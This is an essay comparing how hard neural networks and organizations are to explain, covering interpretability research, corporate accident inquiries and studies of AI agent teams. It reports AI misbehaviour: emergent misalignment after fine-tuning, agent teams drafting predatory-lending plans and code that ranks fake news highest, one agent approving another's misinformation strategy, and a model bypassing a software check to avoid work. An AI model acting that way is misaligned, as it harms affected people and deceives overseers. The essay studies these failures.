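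| *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation* | Llama 3.3 70B trained on risky financial advice, steered towards honesty | 40.7% | 20.8% or 24.2%, depending on the method |

The most striking figures in the table are the best cases. Only about a fifth of the features that Vetter and colleagues picked as likely causes produced misalignment at all, though randomly chosen features almost never had any effect. Haseeb and Tahir's selected heads also beat random sets of heads, but the test used only nine questions.

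A feature that can produce misalignment may not be the one through which fine-tuning caused it. In two of Vetter and colleagues' models, the features that were best at producing misalignment did not reliably reduce it when the researchers subtracted them.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, challenge the idea that misaligned models share an evil persona. They compared the misalignment directions of different models on a similarity scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. In one model family, the directions from bad medical advice and bad financial advice scored 0.77, but those from bad medical advice and insecure code scored −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made that model more misaligned.

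They argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalization from the training data. The closer a question was to that data in the original model's activations, the worse the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. Their evidence makes a single universal direction unlikely but is compatible with a few directions that each cover a family of similar datasets. Wang and colleagues had already noticed that their model trained on insecure code had a more unusual pattern of active features than their models trained on bad advice.

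### How much the methods miss

Lindsey and colleagues say that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases the graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Ameisen and colleagues tested how closely a replacement model matches the original. Their best replacement for a small research model predicted the same next word as the original in about half of the test cases, which excluded those where the original was wrong or very confident. For any one prompt, they can correct the mismatch by adding "error nodes", which have no known meaning. The graphs also show what information the attention heads moved from one word to another, but not why they moved it.

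The dictionaries of features that sparse autoencoders learn have similar gaps. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial data whose true features they knew, and the autoencoders recovered only 9 percent of them. The share may be higher or lower in real networks, but nobody has a list of their true features to check against.

Simpler tools sometimes work better than sparse autoencoders. At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt missing from the training data. Sparse autoencoders did worse than *linear probes*, simple classifiers that work directly on a network's activations. Partly because of this result, the team lowered the priority of basic research on sparse autoencoders. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues,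 2025) also found that simple methods could match sparse autoencoders.

These comparisons mostly concern tasks where researchers already know what they are looking for and have labelled examples of it. Wang and colleagues did not know which features to look for in GPT-4o, and found the answer faster with a dictionary than with simpler methods. A dictionary may therefore still be useful to investigators who do not yet know what to look for.

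Barez, Wu and colleagues reviewed the whole field in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) and warned of a growing "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it. They consider it unclear whether current methods can deal with the most serious failures, such as a model that hides its aims. Lindsey and colleagues are similarly cautious about using attribution graphs as a safety check. Finding nothing dangerous in a model's graphs would be only modest evidence that the model was safe, because there is a significant chance that the graphs would have missed the problem.

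## Is a neural network easier to explain than an organization?

One argument that a network should be much easier to explain than an organization is that researchers have access that accident investigators lack. Researchers who trace a network's circuits can record every number in it. As long as they keep the software and any random choices the same, they can also replay an input and change one part at a time. Valukas could not rerun GM's March 2005 committee meeting with one more person in the room. A saved copy of the network also doesn't change, and researchers can examine it without relying on witnesses, who may refuse questions or hire lawyers.

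The opposite argument is that an organization is easier to explain because its parts are people who talk, keep notes in ordinary language and have jobs with meaningful names. Anyone who reads "tooling cost" in GM's committee papers can recognize it as a reason, while a researcher who finds an activation of 0.5 in a neural network has to work out what it stands for before she can use it to explain anything.

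Both arguments depend on premises that seem obvious but are less secure when applied to hard examples.

### A chip with nothing hidden

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested whether being able to record everything in a machine is enough to explain it. They studied the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that ran early home computers and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. Engineers understand this chip completely, so the researchers could check their conclusions against how it actually works. Another team had photographed the chip through a microscope and mapped 3,510 of its transistors, the tiny switches that carry out its computations, accurately enough to simulate it. Jonas and Kording treated the simulated chip as a brain and three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as its behaviours.

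They began with a version of the lesion study, in which neuroscientists look at what an animal or person can no longer do after damage to part of the brain. They forced one transistor at a time to stay switched on and checked whether each game still drew its first picture.

| Result of forcing one transistor on | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games failed | 1,560 |
| Two games failed | 200 |
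| One game failed | 186 |
| No game failed | About 1,565 |

Each of the 186 transistors only helps with some simple operation, such as adding two binary digits, that one game happened to need and the others did not. Jonas and Kording therefore say it would be "grossly misleading" to call some of them "Donkey Kong transistors". Suppose GM had sent home one employee at a time and checked which models it could still build. If only one clerk knew how to order a bolt used in the Cobalt, he would look like the Cobalt employee, but the test would not show why the car was designed as it was.

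The other methods also found real patterns but did not explain how the chip works. An analysis of part of the wiring sorted the transistors into several types, although the chip has only one physical type. Some transistors seemed to respond strongly to the brightness of the last dot drawn on the screen, but the ones the researchers examined had no direct connection with it. Average activity in different areas of the chip showed brain-like rhythms, but these were only a by-product of the computation.

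Granger causality, which tests whether one signal's past helps to predict another signal, did better. It correctly found that the registers, which hold numbers temporarily, influence the accumulator, which holds results. In *Pitfall*, though, it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. When the researchers reduced the chip's activity to six patterns, some of them matched the clock and the signal that switches the chip between reading and writing memory. But none of the methods revealed the cycle that engineering students learn, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out.

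The test put the methods at a disadvantage in some ways. The games started up but nobody played them, so the chip never used many of its functions. Jonas and Kording thought they would have learned more by running code that used one function at a time. A better theory would also have helped. If they had known that processors contain circuits for adding, they could have looked for one.

Later responses mostly accept the result but disagree about the remedy. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) concludes that the researchers had enough data but no prior theory of which structures do which jobs. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* attributes the problem to changing one element at a time. Damage in one place can affect distant parts, so even changing every element in turn may mislead. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) adds that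 a good account must preserve how a system computes, since two systems can produce the same output by different steps.

Today's interpretability methods are better suited to the problem because they look for features spread across many neurons, but researchers can't check their results against a known answer as Jonas and Kording could. An organization chart gives a rough theory of which part does what, which the chip experiment lacked.

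### What replays leave out

Researchers can rerun a neural network with one input changed, but they can't do the same with the world outside it. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) describes a company whose female employees are less productive because it treats women badly. An algorithm trained on the company's records may predict that a female applicant will perform poorly. An investigator can run her application again with only her sex changed and see whether the prediction improves. This test won't show how well she would work at a company that treated women decently.

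Even the narrower test can go wrong. If the algorithm never receives an applicant's race, it may still use her neighbourhood as a substitute, and an investigator who didn't think to check neighbourhoods could miss this. Similarly, engineers could repeatedly run Boeing's MCAS software with the false reading from the Lion Air flight and watch it push the plane's nose down, but they would not learn why Boeing had connected it to one sensor.

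A network's owner can hire a lawyer to resist having it examined. American courts have used a program called COMPAS to estimate how likely defendants are to reoffend. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, cite it as a program that is opaque because its owner keeps it private, although its documentation indicates that it is not too complex to understand. An owner can also delete an old version or lose track of the training data. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore want the law to make companies store all of an algorithm's components, including its training data. They warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect.

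### How much it helps that people can talk

Being able to question an organization's members is also less reliable than it looks. A GM engineer denied having changed the ignition switch, and the Fogbank workers could not have mentioned an impurity they did not know mattered. The crew of the ship Hutchins studied settled into a new way of working before any of them could describe it. Language models can also be questioned, but when one added 36 and 59, its explanation described a method it had not used.

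Job titles can mislead in the same way as a researcher's label for a feature. The purpose of GM's VAPIR committee was to catch faults that spread between systems, and a reader who knew only that would wrongly assume that it had considered the airbags.

Still, words help cause an organization's decisions, which they don't do inside most of a network. When a GM engineer wrote that a repair cost too much, colleagues read the sentence and acted on it, whereas a researcher's label for a feature has no effect on the network. An investigator who reads old memos is therefore reading part of what caused a decision, in a language she already knows, even if some of the memos are false.

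### Running 2005 again at General Motors

Suppose Valukas had a complete recording of every GM employee's brain and a machine that could rerun 2005 with one change. If he changed nothing, the year would repeat exactly.

His team would first have to interpret the recordings, which would be no better labelled than the chip's transistors. *Mind Causality* argues that the brain has several routes to an action, and that measuring which one was active could in principle be more reliable than asking people, who sometimes invent reasons they sincerely believe. Such a measurement might distinguish a habit from a deliberate choice, but finding out what a manager was thinking about would also require translating patterns of brain activity into thoughts.

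If the team had a perfect dictionary as well, it could settle most questions about what people knew and intended. It would learn whether the manager who kept the word "stall" out of the 2005 bulletin thought the Cobalt was dangerous, and whether anyone at the first recall meeting knew that a slipping key could disable the airbags and chose not to mention it. Blame depends heavily on such facts, and the real inquiry had to rely on testimony for many of them.

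Reruns would show what made a difference. The team could have an airbag engineer tell the recall meeting what happens when the key slips. If GM then recalled the car, the team would know that the missing information mattered. The team could also make the improved key free and see whether engineers still abandoned it.

However, changing one thing at a time can hide a cause. If all three people at the recall meeting wanted to drop the case, changing one person's mind might not change the outcome, as with the three managers who voted to keep selling a dangerous product. Testing changes in pairs as well would solve this, but for a list of 1,000 possible changes, it would add 499,500 reruns to the 1,000 needed to test each change alone.

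A single rerun could also mislead by chance. Holding up one engineer in traffic might change who attended a meeting, and eventually whether GM recalled the car. The team would therefore have to repeat each test with small variations. If a recall followed in 90 of 100 reruns where the airbag engineer explained the danger, but in only 5 of 100 where he talked about something else, that would be strong evidence that his explanation made a recall more likely.

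Even with the machine, someone would have to suspect the airbags before thinking of the right change to try. The machine reruns only GM, so it could not show whether another car maker would have made the same mistake. Its results also wouldn't settle whether a manager who didn't know about the danger should have asked. If a committee never had a shared reason for its decision, even a perfect reading of every brain would find only the members' separate reasons, though the team would then know it could stop looking for a shared one.

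Interpretability researchers already have the recordings and the reruns, but they lack the perfect dictionary that Valukas has in this thought experiment.

### Do people demand too much of algorithms?

Cox (2026) notes in *Hardwiring Hercules* that people have long disagreed about whether it is reasonable to be uneasy when machines replace human decision-makers. Much of the argument is about whether people are any easier to understand than machines.

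Kleinberg and colleagues think that algorithms can make discrimination easier to prove. They accept that nobody can tell what such an algorithm will do by reading its code, but an investigator can run it and examine how people built it. When a police force trains an algorithm to choose recruits, for example, someone has to specify what counts as a good officer. If they choose the number of arrests, the algorithm will favour people who are likely to make many arrests over people who get on well with the community. An investigator can look up that choice if the police force has kept its records. By contrast, a human recruiter spends an average of six seconds on a résumé, and how she weighs what she sees is largely a mystery.

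This argument is convincing when the question is where a gap between groups of applicants comes from. But many of the answers are facts about the people who chose the data and the goal. An investigator who asks why those people chose to use arrests must again rely on memos and witnesses.

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), the philosopher John Zerilli and three colleagues worried that people hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. A loan officer can justify a refusal by saying the applicant's income was unstable, and nobody asks what happened in her brain. Zerilli and his colleagues argued that similar explanations should be enough for algorithms. They drew on Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, in which we explain a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals,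 as chess players do when they say a computer wants to protect its queen.

According to the British Psychological Society, Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues similarly suspect that people judge algorithms more harshly than humans because they mistakenly believe they understand how other people decide.

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend the double standard with the example of the 737 MAX. Described from the intentional stance, the software "believed" that the nose was too high and "decided" to push it down. To prevent another crash, though, people need to know about the design, above all that the software relied on one sensor. Günther and Kasirzadeh add that people can inspect and change an algorithm much more easily than a brain, so people are more responsible for what an algorithm does and should therefore demand more of it.

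The MCAS example reveals little about neural networks, because engineers had written the rules that MCAS followed. Günther and Kasirzadeh's other argument applies better to networks. A network that recognizes dogs may rely on a combination of pixel colours that people have no word for. Saying that it "believes" dogs have four legs would then be fiction, and would not reliably predict its answers. Researchers have since labelled many features inside networks. This weakens the argument but doesn't refute it, because the labels cover only part of what a network does. In a later paper, Zerilli still holds that intentional explanations are often enough to judge whether a decision is justified, but considers cases that require deeper explanations.

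In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill grants that AI may be just as transparent as people but argues that what stays hidden is different. We don't fully understand how the brain makes someone duck when a bat swings towards their eyes, but practically everyone ducks. People's hidden processes are similar from one person to the next, change slowly and are fairly safe. AI systems learn from different data, have different goals and change quickly, so their hidden processes could produce decisions that no human would make.

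Hill's argument supports trusting people more than machines, but it doesn't extend easily to organizations. Companies differ greatly and can reorganize within months. At NASA and Boeing, people with ordinary minds took part in decisions that few of them would have made alone with all the facts.

Part of the dispute comes from the word "why". Müller's *Deep opacity in AI* (2025) points out that someone who asks why a bank refused her a credit card usually wants a justification as well as a cause. In his view, we currently need the people who use AI systems to be able to explain the decisions they base on them. Internet Policy Review's *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability* argues that opaque AI could plausibly meet the law's standards if those standards require only good justifying reasons. It also notes that people tend to fit explanations to their decisions afterwards,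 which is partly why the law demands reasons that someone can review. But a system that only had to produce good reasons could offer an acceptable reason that had not produced the decision, as the Commerce Department did in the census case.

### Can institutions make up for opaque minds?

The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure argued in 2021 that comparing a network with a single human mind is a mistake, because people often reason within institutions that can correct for the limits of each person's thinking. For instance, a judge has to publish her reasons, and a higher court can reject them. Maclure concluded that organizations that automate decisions affecting people's rights, opportunities or wellbeing should be legally required to show that they can explain and justify those decisions.

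*Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* points out that an explanation we find ourselves can be as good as one the decision-maker gives us. Shared habits and social norms can sometimes explain a decision when the person who made it cannot. Vaughan's account of NASA is an explanation of this kind, and Boisjoly's dislike of it does not make it wrong.

The accident cases fit poorly with Maclure's argument, because all three organizations had institutions that were supposed to catch mistakes. NASA's reviews shortened an analysis until it no longer mentioned temperature, GM's committees never considered the danger as a whole, and Boeing's certification papers no longer matched the aircraft. These procedures did not compensate for what individuals failed to understand, and in some ways made it harder for anyone to understand. Good explanations came only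 after people had died, from outsiders who could demand documents.

Maclure could reply that these were bad institutions and that he is defending good ones. That is fair, and the Supreme Court rejected the official reason for the census question. But the Court was independent of the Commerce Department, whereas the engineers who checked MCAS for the FAA worked for Boeing. Institutions seem to make up for opaque minds mainly when the people checking are independent and can get the evidence. Having a review procedure isn't enough to show that an organization meets those conditions.

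More recent proposals face the same problem. Herrera and Calderón (2025), in *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw*, distinguish opacity that better documentation or less secrecy would remove from opacity caused by a system's complexity. They would reduce the first kind and manage the second through audits, ethics boards and outside certification. In their example, a hospital uses a network that nobody fully understands to examine chest X-rays, but limits what the network can do alone, documents every diagnosis and lets patients consult a doctor. But passengers who boarded the 737 MAX also trusted its certification, which had missed a dangerous flaw.

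Doboszewski and Elder set a more demanding condition. Astronomers turn sparse, noisy signals from radio telescopes into pictures of black holes, and machine learning could speed up this work. Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers may rely on an opaque method if other methods independently check its results, and that they then have little need to look inside it. They also warn that some simulations astronomers use are themselves opaque, and that machine learning built on them could reproduce their faults.

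By this standard, the FAA's review of MCAS was a weak check because it depended on Boeing's description of the system. A second sensor would have been a much better check. Independent checks can show that a system is wrong, but someone still has to find out why.

### Where each comes out ahead

| | Neural network | Organization | Easier to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Testers can run a copy on new inputs, though never on all of them | Rules and habits make routine decisions predictable, but there is no copy to test | Network |
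| Changes that would have altered the outcome | Researchers can change a part and replay | Investigators have one history and a few similar cases | Network |
| Reasons | Researchers must label features first, and a label may not amount to a reason | People state reasons, which investigators can check against records | Organization |
| Scale | Billions of unnamed parameters, which software can search | Thousands of people with named jobs and unreadable brains | Organization for a rough account, network for a detailed one |
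| Change over time | Weights stay fixed between updates, and developers can save old versions | Staff leave and forget, and nobody can save the old organization | Network, if someone saved it |

A network is easier to predict than an organization, but the difference is smaller than it appears in the table. Testers can run a copy to see how the network responds to one input, but they still don't know which untested inputs are dangerous. Emergent misalignment, for example, appeared in answers to questions unrelated to the training data. Someone who understands how a company makes financial decisions can sometimes predict its response to a situation it has never faced.

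Organizations are better able to give reasons than neural networks, but this advantage is also limited because it applies mainly to the individuals within them. GM's engineers could explain why they rejected a particular repair, but the company as a whole may have had no reason for leaving the switch in its cars.

As neural networks grow, explaining them could eventually become more like explaining an organization. Sarkar (2022) suggests that models may approach the complexity of human behaviour, and that the difficulty of explaining people gives some idea of how hard explaining such models would be. We know other people's thoughts only from what they say and do, whereas researchers can record what happens inside a model of any size. However, a larger model gives them more to interpret.

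The answer also depends on who is asking. Zednik notes that a developer who wants to improve a lending system needs to know about its parameters or internal representations, while other people need different explanations. A rejected applicant may only want to know whether a higher income would have changed the result, which the bank can find out in seconds by rerunning the system. If she wants to know why the bank uses that system at all, she will have to ask the bank's managers.

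The network's most durable advantage may be that researchers can study a saved copy years later. If its owner has kept the files, researchers in 2036 will be able to study a network from 2026 with tools that do not exist yet, while GM's engineers will remember less about 2005 every year.

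## What changes when the organization is made of AI agents, or builds them?

Some organizations now consist of *AI agents*, language models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as web search or a code editor. Developers can give agents different jobs and let them message one another. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. It can be hard to explain what such a team does, both because many agents contribute and because each agent is itself a neural network with billions of parameters.

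### Better business, worse ethics

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares teams of agents with single agents running the same model. The experiments mainly used Claude models from Anthropic, where several of the researchers work. "Aligned" here means that a model keeps to the principles its developer has published.

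In ten of the twelve tasks, the agents had to write a consultancy proposal. The researchers modelled these tasks on misconduct that US agencies had penalized. In one task, a bank wants 25 percent more profit from lending and mentions that its most profitable customers are often poorer or minority households who keep refinancing their loans. In the team version, managers, specialists and interns emailed one another, and a "communication director" wrote the proposal. In the single-agent version, the researchers gave one agent the same list of roles and told it to simulate the discussion. Other AI models then graded the proposals for business value and ethics.

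In the other two tasks, a project manager divided the work of writing software among coding agents, who approved each other's code. One program had to recommend 50 news articles from a collection in which fake stories tended to attract more views. The other had to choose which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, and treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. Here the ethics score depended on how many fake stories the program recommended or how many sepsis cases it missed.

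The table gives the average team score minus the average single-agent score, on a scale from 0 to 1, for two Claude models from 2025.

| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| News | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

Refusals explain only part of the Opus 4.1 consultancy gap in ethics scores between single agents and teams. Single agents refused more often, and refusals scored high, but leaving them out shrank the gap only from 2.92 to 2.27 points on the original seven-point scale. People also rated 74 proposals without knowing which came from teams, giving teams an average ethics score of 0.38 and single agents 0.72. Only one person rated each proposal, but the result makes it less likely that the AI graders were just rewarding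 cautious wording.

Sonnet 4, an older Claude model, showed large gaps between how ethically it behaved alone and in a team, but with Opus 4.5 the gap nearly disappeared in two of the three settings. OpenAI's models mostly did not show large gaps. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone, and teams of GPT-5-mini often failed to format their emails correctly. Shen and colleagues therefore claim only that, in some realistic cases, a model that behaves well alone may not do so in a team.

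### Did dividing the work cause the gap?

Their explanation begins with one agent's first draft, which specialists then improve step by step. Each specialist works on a narrow question, such as a revenue forecast, and tends to ignore constraints outside that question. Agents with broader roles raised ethical concerns, but the specialists ignored their emails and later stopped writing to them. Agents who refused to take part lost contact with the others in the same way, so the communication director heard mainly from those who cooperated.

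In one run of the bank task, the team proposed looking for customers in postal areas with household incomes below $45,000. When its members raised ethical concerns, the team added a plan to document business reasons in case regulators asked. The proposal scored 5.5 out of 7 for business and 2.5 for ethics. A single agent refused the same request, suggested an alternative, and scored 2 for business and 7 for ethics.

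In a run of the news task, one agent wrote documentation saying that the program should limit misinformation, while another wrote code that ranked articles by this formula:

priority = 0.7 × misinformation score + 0.3 × confidence

With a confidence of 0.8, the team's formula gives an article with a misinformation score of 0.9 a priority of 0.87, and one with a score of 0.1 a priority of 0.31. The program therefore put fake stories at the top, and they made up 88 percent of its recommendations. A single agent working alone wrote a formula that penalized misinformation, and fake stories made up 20 percent of its program's recommendations. The team's formula would make sense in a tool that flags suspicious articles for moderators, so the agent that wrote it may have misunderstood what the ranking was for.

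The evidence for this explanation comes mainly from reading transcripts, which cannot rule out other causes. One possible cause is that teams tried a wider range of methods than single agents did. In the sepsis task, single agents running Opus 4.5 mostly used a simple method that treated everyone by default. Their ethics scores were excellent, but perhaps only because they never found a cheaper policy. A more inventive single agent might have made the same trade-off as a team.

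Discussion alone may also change a model's judgement. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) tested six models on moral dilemmas, alone and in groups of two or three, without dividing the dilemmas into specialist tasks. All six judged it more acceptable to harm one person to benefit others after discussing the case in a group.

Shen and colleagues also assembled 90 consultancies at random, of 3 to 16 agents each, and found that their structure made little difference. This suggests that the gap doesn't depend on a particular organization chart, but all 90 divided the work. A better test would be to give every specialist the full brief and see whether the gap closed. Another would be to have a single agent do the same narrow tasks one after another. According to the paper's introduction, adding reviewers did not close the gap, but the paper gives no results for this.

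*Aligning AI Teams* (2026) investigates the mechanism more directly, using interventions and mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through a suspected intermediate cause. It focuses on diffused responsibility and concludes that giving one agent authority over the outcome can prevent it. In *Worse Together* (2026), Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues studied agents that each served a different user, and found that a designated leader and clear priorities helped when the agents shared a budget. This fits the idea of diffused responsibility, but a leader may also help just by keeping the work organized.

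### What a complete log leaves out

Someone investigating a team of AI agents can have evidence that Valukas lacked when he investigated GM. The software can record every message. The investigator can restore the team to an earlier moment, change one email, and rerun it many times to account for chance. She can also question a copy of one agent without alerting the others.

Even so, the log may not contain a decision. According to Shen and colleagues, the agents that wrote the news program's documentation and its code did not see each other's work. If so, a full log would contain the stated aim and the code that defeated it, but no choice to promote fake news. In another case the paper describes, agents did make a choice. One devised a strategy to maximize misinformation and asked another to approve it. The second agent approved it, although it had written a more balanced method itself.

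In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how well AI tools can find the cause of a failure in complete logs. They collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems, and experts labelled the component responsible and the decisive step, the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. If a later agent was supposed to catch the mistake, the experts blamed that agent for missing it. The labels therefore depend partly on a view of what each agent was supposed to do.

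With full logs, the best method without reruns identified the right component 66 percent of the time and the right step 30 percent of the time. Its accuracy on the step fell to 17 percent when the logs left out what each agent had received and how the system was set up. Letting a tool rerun the system raised step accuracy only from 30 to 33 percent. Newer models may do better, but an investigator who can replay events still has to work out which change to try.

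There may also be no single right answer. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026), three experts examined the same 289 complete logs and disagreed about which step had caused the failure in up to about 60 percent of cases. One analyst might blame an early step because they think the agents should have searched the web first, while another might consider that step reasonable. People who draw AcciMaps of human accidents disagree about causal links in much the same way.

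Motives are harder still to establish. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating bad behaviour by AI models, separates cases where a model knew it was going against the user's wishes from cases where it made a mistake. In one investigation, the model Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic check to software and save its work. Existing errors in the software blocked the model, and in 13 percent of runs it bypassed the check instead of fixing the errors.

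The researchers suspected that the model was avoiding work. When they reduced the number of errors, it dodged the check less often, as they had predicted. They then let it choose how thoroughly its work would be reviewed, and it was no more likely to choose a narrow review when it had cheated. They concluded that the model was avoiding work, but found no substantial evidence that it was knowingly defying its developer. They acknowledged that they could easily be wrong.

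Such experiments are possible only if someone saved the messages and files, and a rerun may still differ if the agents used outside services that have since changed. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI trying to reconstruct why a group of agents had acted as it did. Asking the agents is quicker but less reliable. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) found that what agents said about responsibility had little to do with how they compromised.

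A log can show that a specialist ignored an objection without showing why. Finding out may require examining the model's internals, which a business that rents the model over the internet usually can't do. In Shen and colleagues' main comparison, all the agents on a team ran the same model. A reviewer that runs the same model as the agent it reviews is probably a weaker check than an independent one, because the two may share blind spots.

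Großmann (2026) points out in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that people can call almost any harm "unintended" afterwards if nobody specified the intention beforehand. Shen and colleagues avoid this problem by grading agents against principles that Anthropic had already published. They can therefore say that a team fell short of those principles without finding an agent that intended the failure.

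### Are AI companies drifting too?

The companies that build these models are ordinary human organizations. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue that these companies are prone to the kind of drift Vaughan described at NASA, even if their employees are careful and sincere. They take four mechanisms from research on Challenger, the 737 MAX and the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and look for each in AI development.

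| Mechanism | In the earlier disasters | In AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | NASA's schedule left engineers having to prove a launch unsafe | Companies and countries race one another, so people who urge caution have to justify delay |
| False assurance from past success | Each safe shuttle flight made the next approval easier | A release without a disaster seems to show that both the model and its safety tests were good enough |
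| Structural secrecy | Operators at Three Mile Island handled faults informally, so others did not learn from them | Safety teams' concerns may not reach or influence the people who decide on releases |
| Weak independent oversight | Boeing's own employees checked MCAS for the FAA | Companies write, carry out and enforce their own safety policies |

If this is right, a company could complete every safety procedure it has and still be heading for disaster. The comparison is strongest for oversight, because outsiders can read the companies' policies and see who enforces them, and weaker for structural secrecy. Barkett and colleagues cite safety researchers who resigned publicly because they thought their employers put products first. But if managers heard a warning and overruled it, the information did reach them. Perrow's objection that Vaughan underestimated power seems to apply here.

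Their account of Boeing has a similar problem. In normalization of deviance, people sincerely believe that what they are doing is safe. But Barkett and colleagues also write that Boeing's engineers "knew the risks" and that commercial pressure overrode their concerns. This is closer to the view they set out to replace, in which a company weighs profit against danger.

All three cases ended in disaster. Barkett and colleagues say they chose them because investigators had documented them well, and that the cases show how drift works, not how often it ends in failure. This limits the cases' use for judging the risk at AI companies. Suppose that 900 of an industry's 1,000 companies have all four mechanisms, and that ten companies suffer a disaster, including nine with the mechanisms. Someone who studied only the disasters would find the mechanisms in 90 percent of them, even though the risk is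 1 percent both for companies with the mechanisms (9 out of 900) and for those without (1 out of 100).

They also cite a review of 33 studies that found normalization of deviance in every industry it covered, including oil, healthcare and rail. That makes it more plausible that AI companies are affected. It also means that finding the mechanisms there would be little help in judging whether those companies are more dangerous than others.

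Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct proof. The evidence they cite would also fit companies that were learning and adapting under difficult conditions. They accept that AI failures are harder to recognize and measure than a burned O-ring, and that AI companies discuss their own risks much more than NASA or Boeing did. They think awareness doesn't help much if the structure stays the same, but they admit this is hard to verify.

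### What would test the argument

Barkett and colleagues propose comparing successive versions of the companies' published safety policies. If companies are learning, changes should follow new safety findings, and the thresholds for dangerous capabilities should become stricter or more precise. If they are normalizing deviance, the wording should become more permissive, and changes should follow events such as a competitor's release. Whoever classifies the changes should not know what happened just before each one, because a vague revision is easy to read as whatever the theory predicts.

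They also suggest analysing what former employees have said about safety standards. People who resign in protest are not typical, so researchers would need to interview those who stayed as well. The evidence would be more convincing still if people who left different companies independently described the same standard slipping at about the same time.

Neither source would show how far a company's limits had moved in practice. A researcher could find out by listing every test result that an early policy would have treated as a reason to stop, and recording what the company did each time. At NASA, a list like this would have shown the total increase in accepted O-ring damage. The study should include companies that have had no serious incident, and note how often a safety objection delayed a release. Companies hold most of these records, so an outside researcher would need their cooperation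 or a legal right of access.
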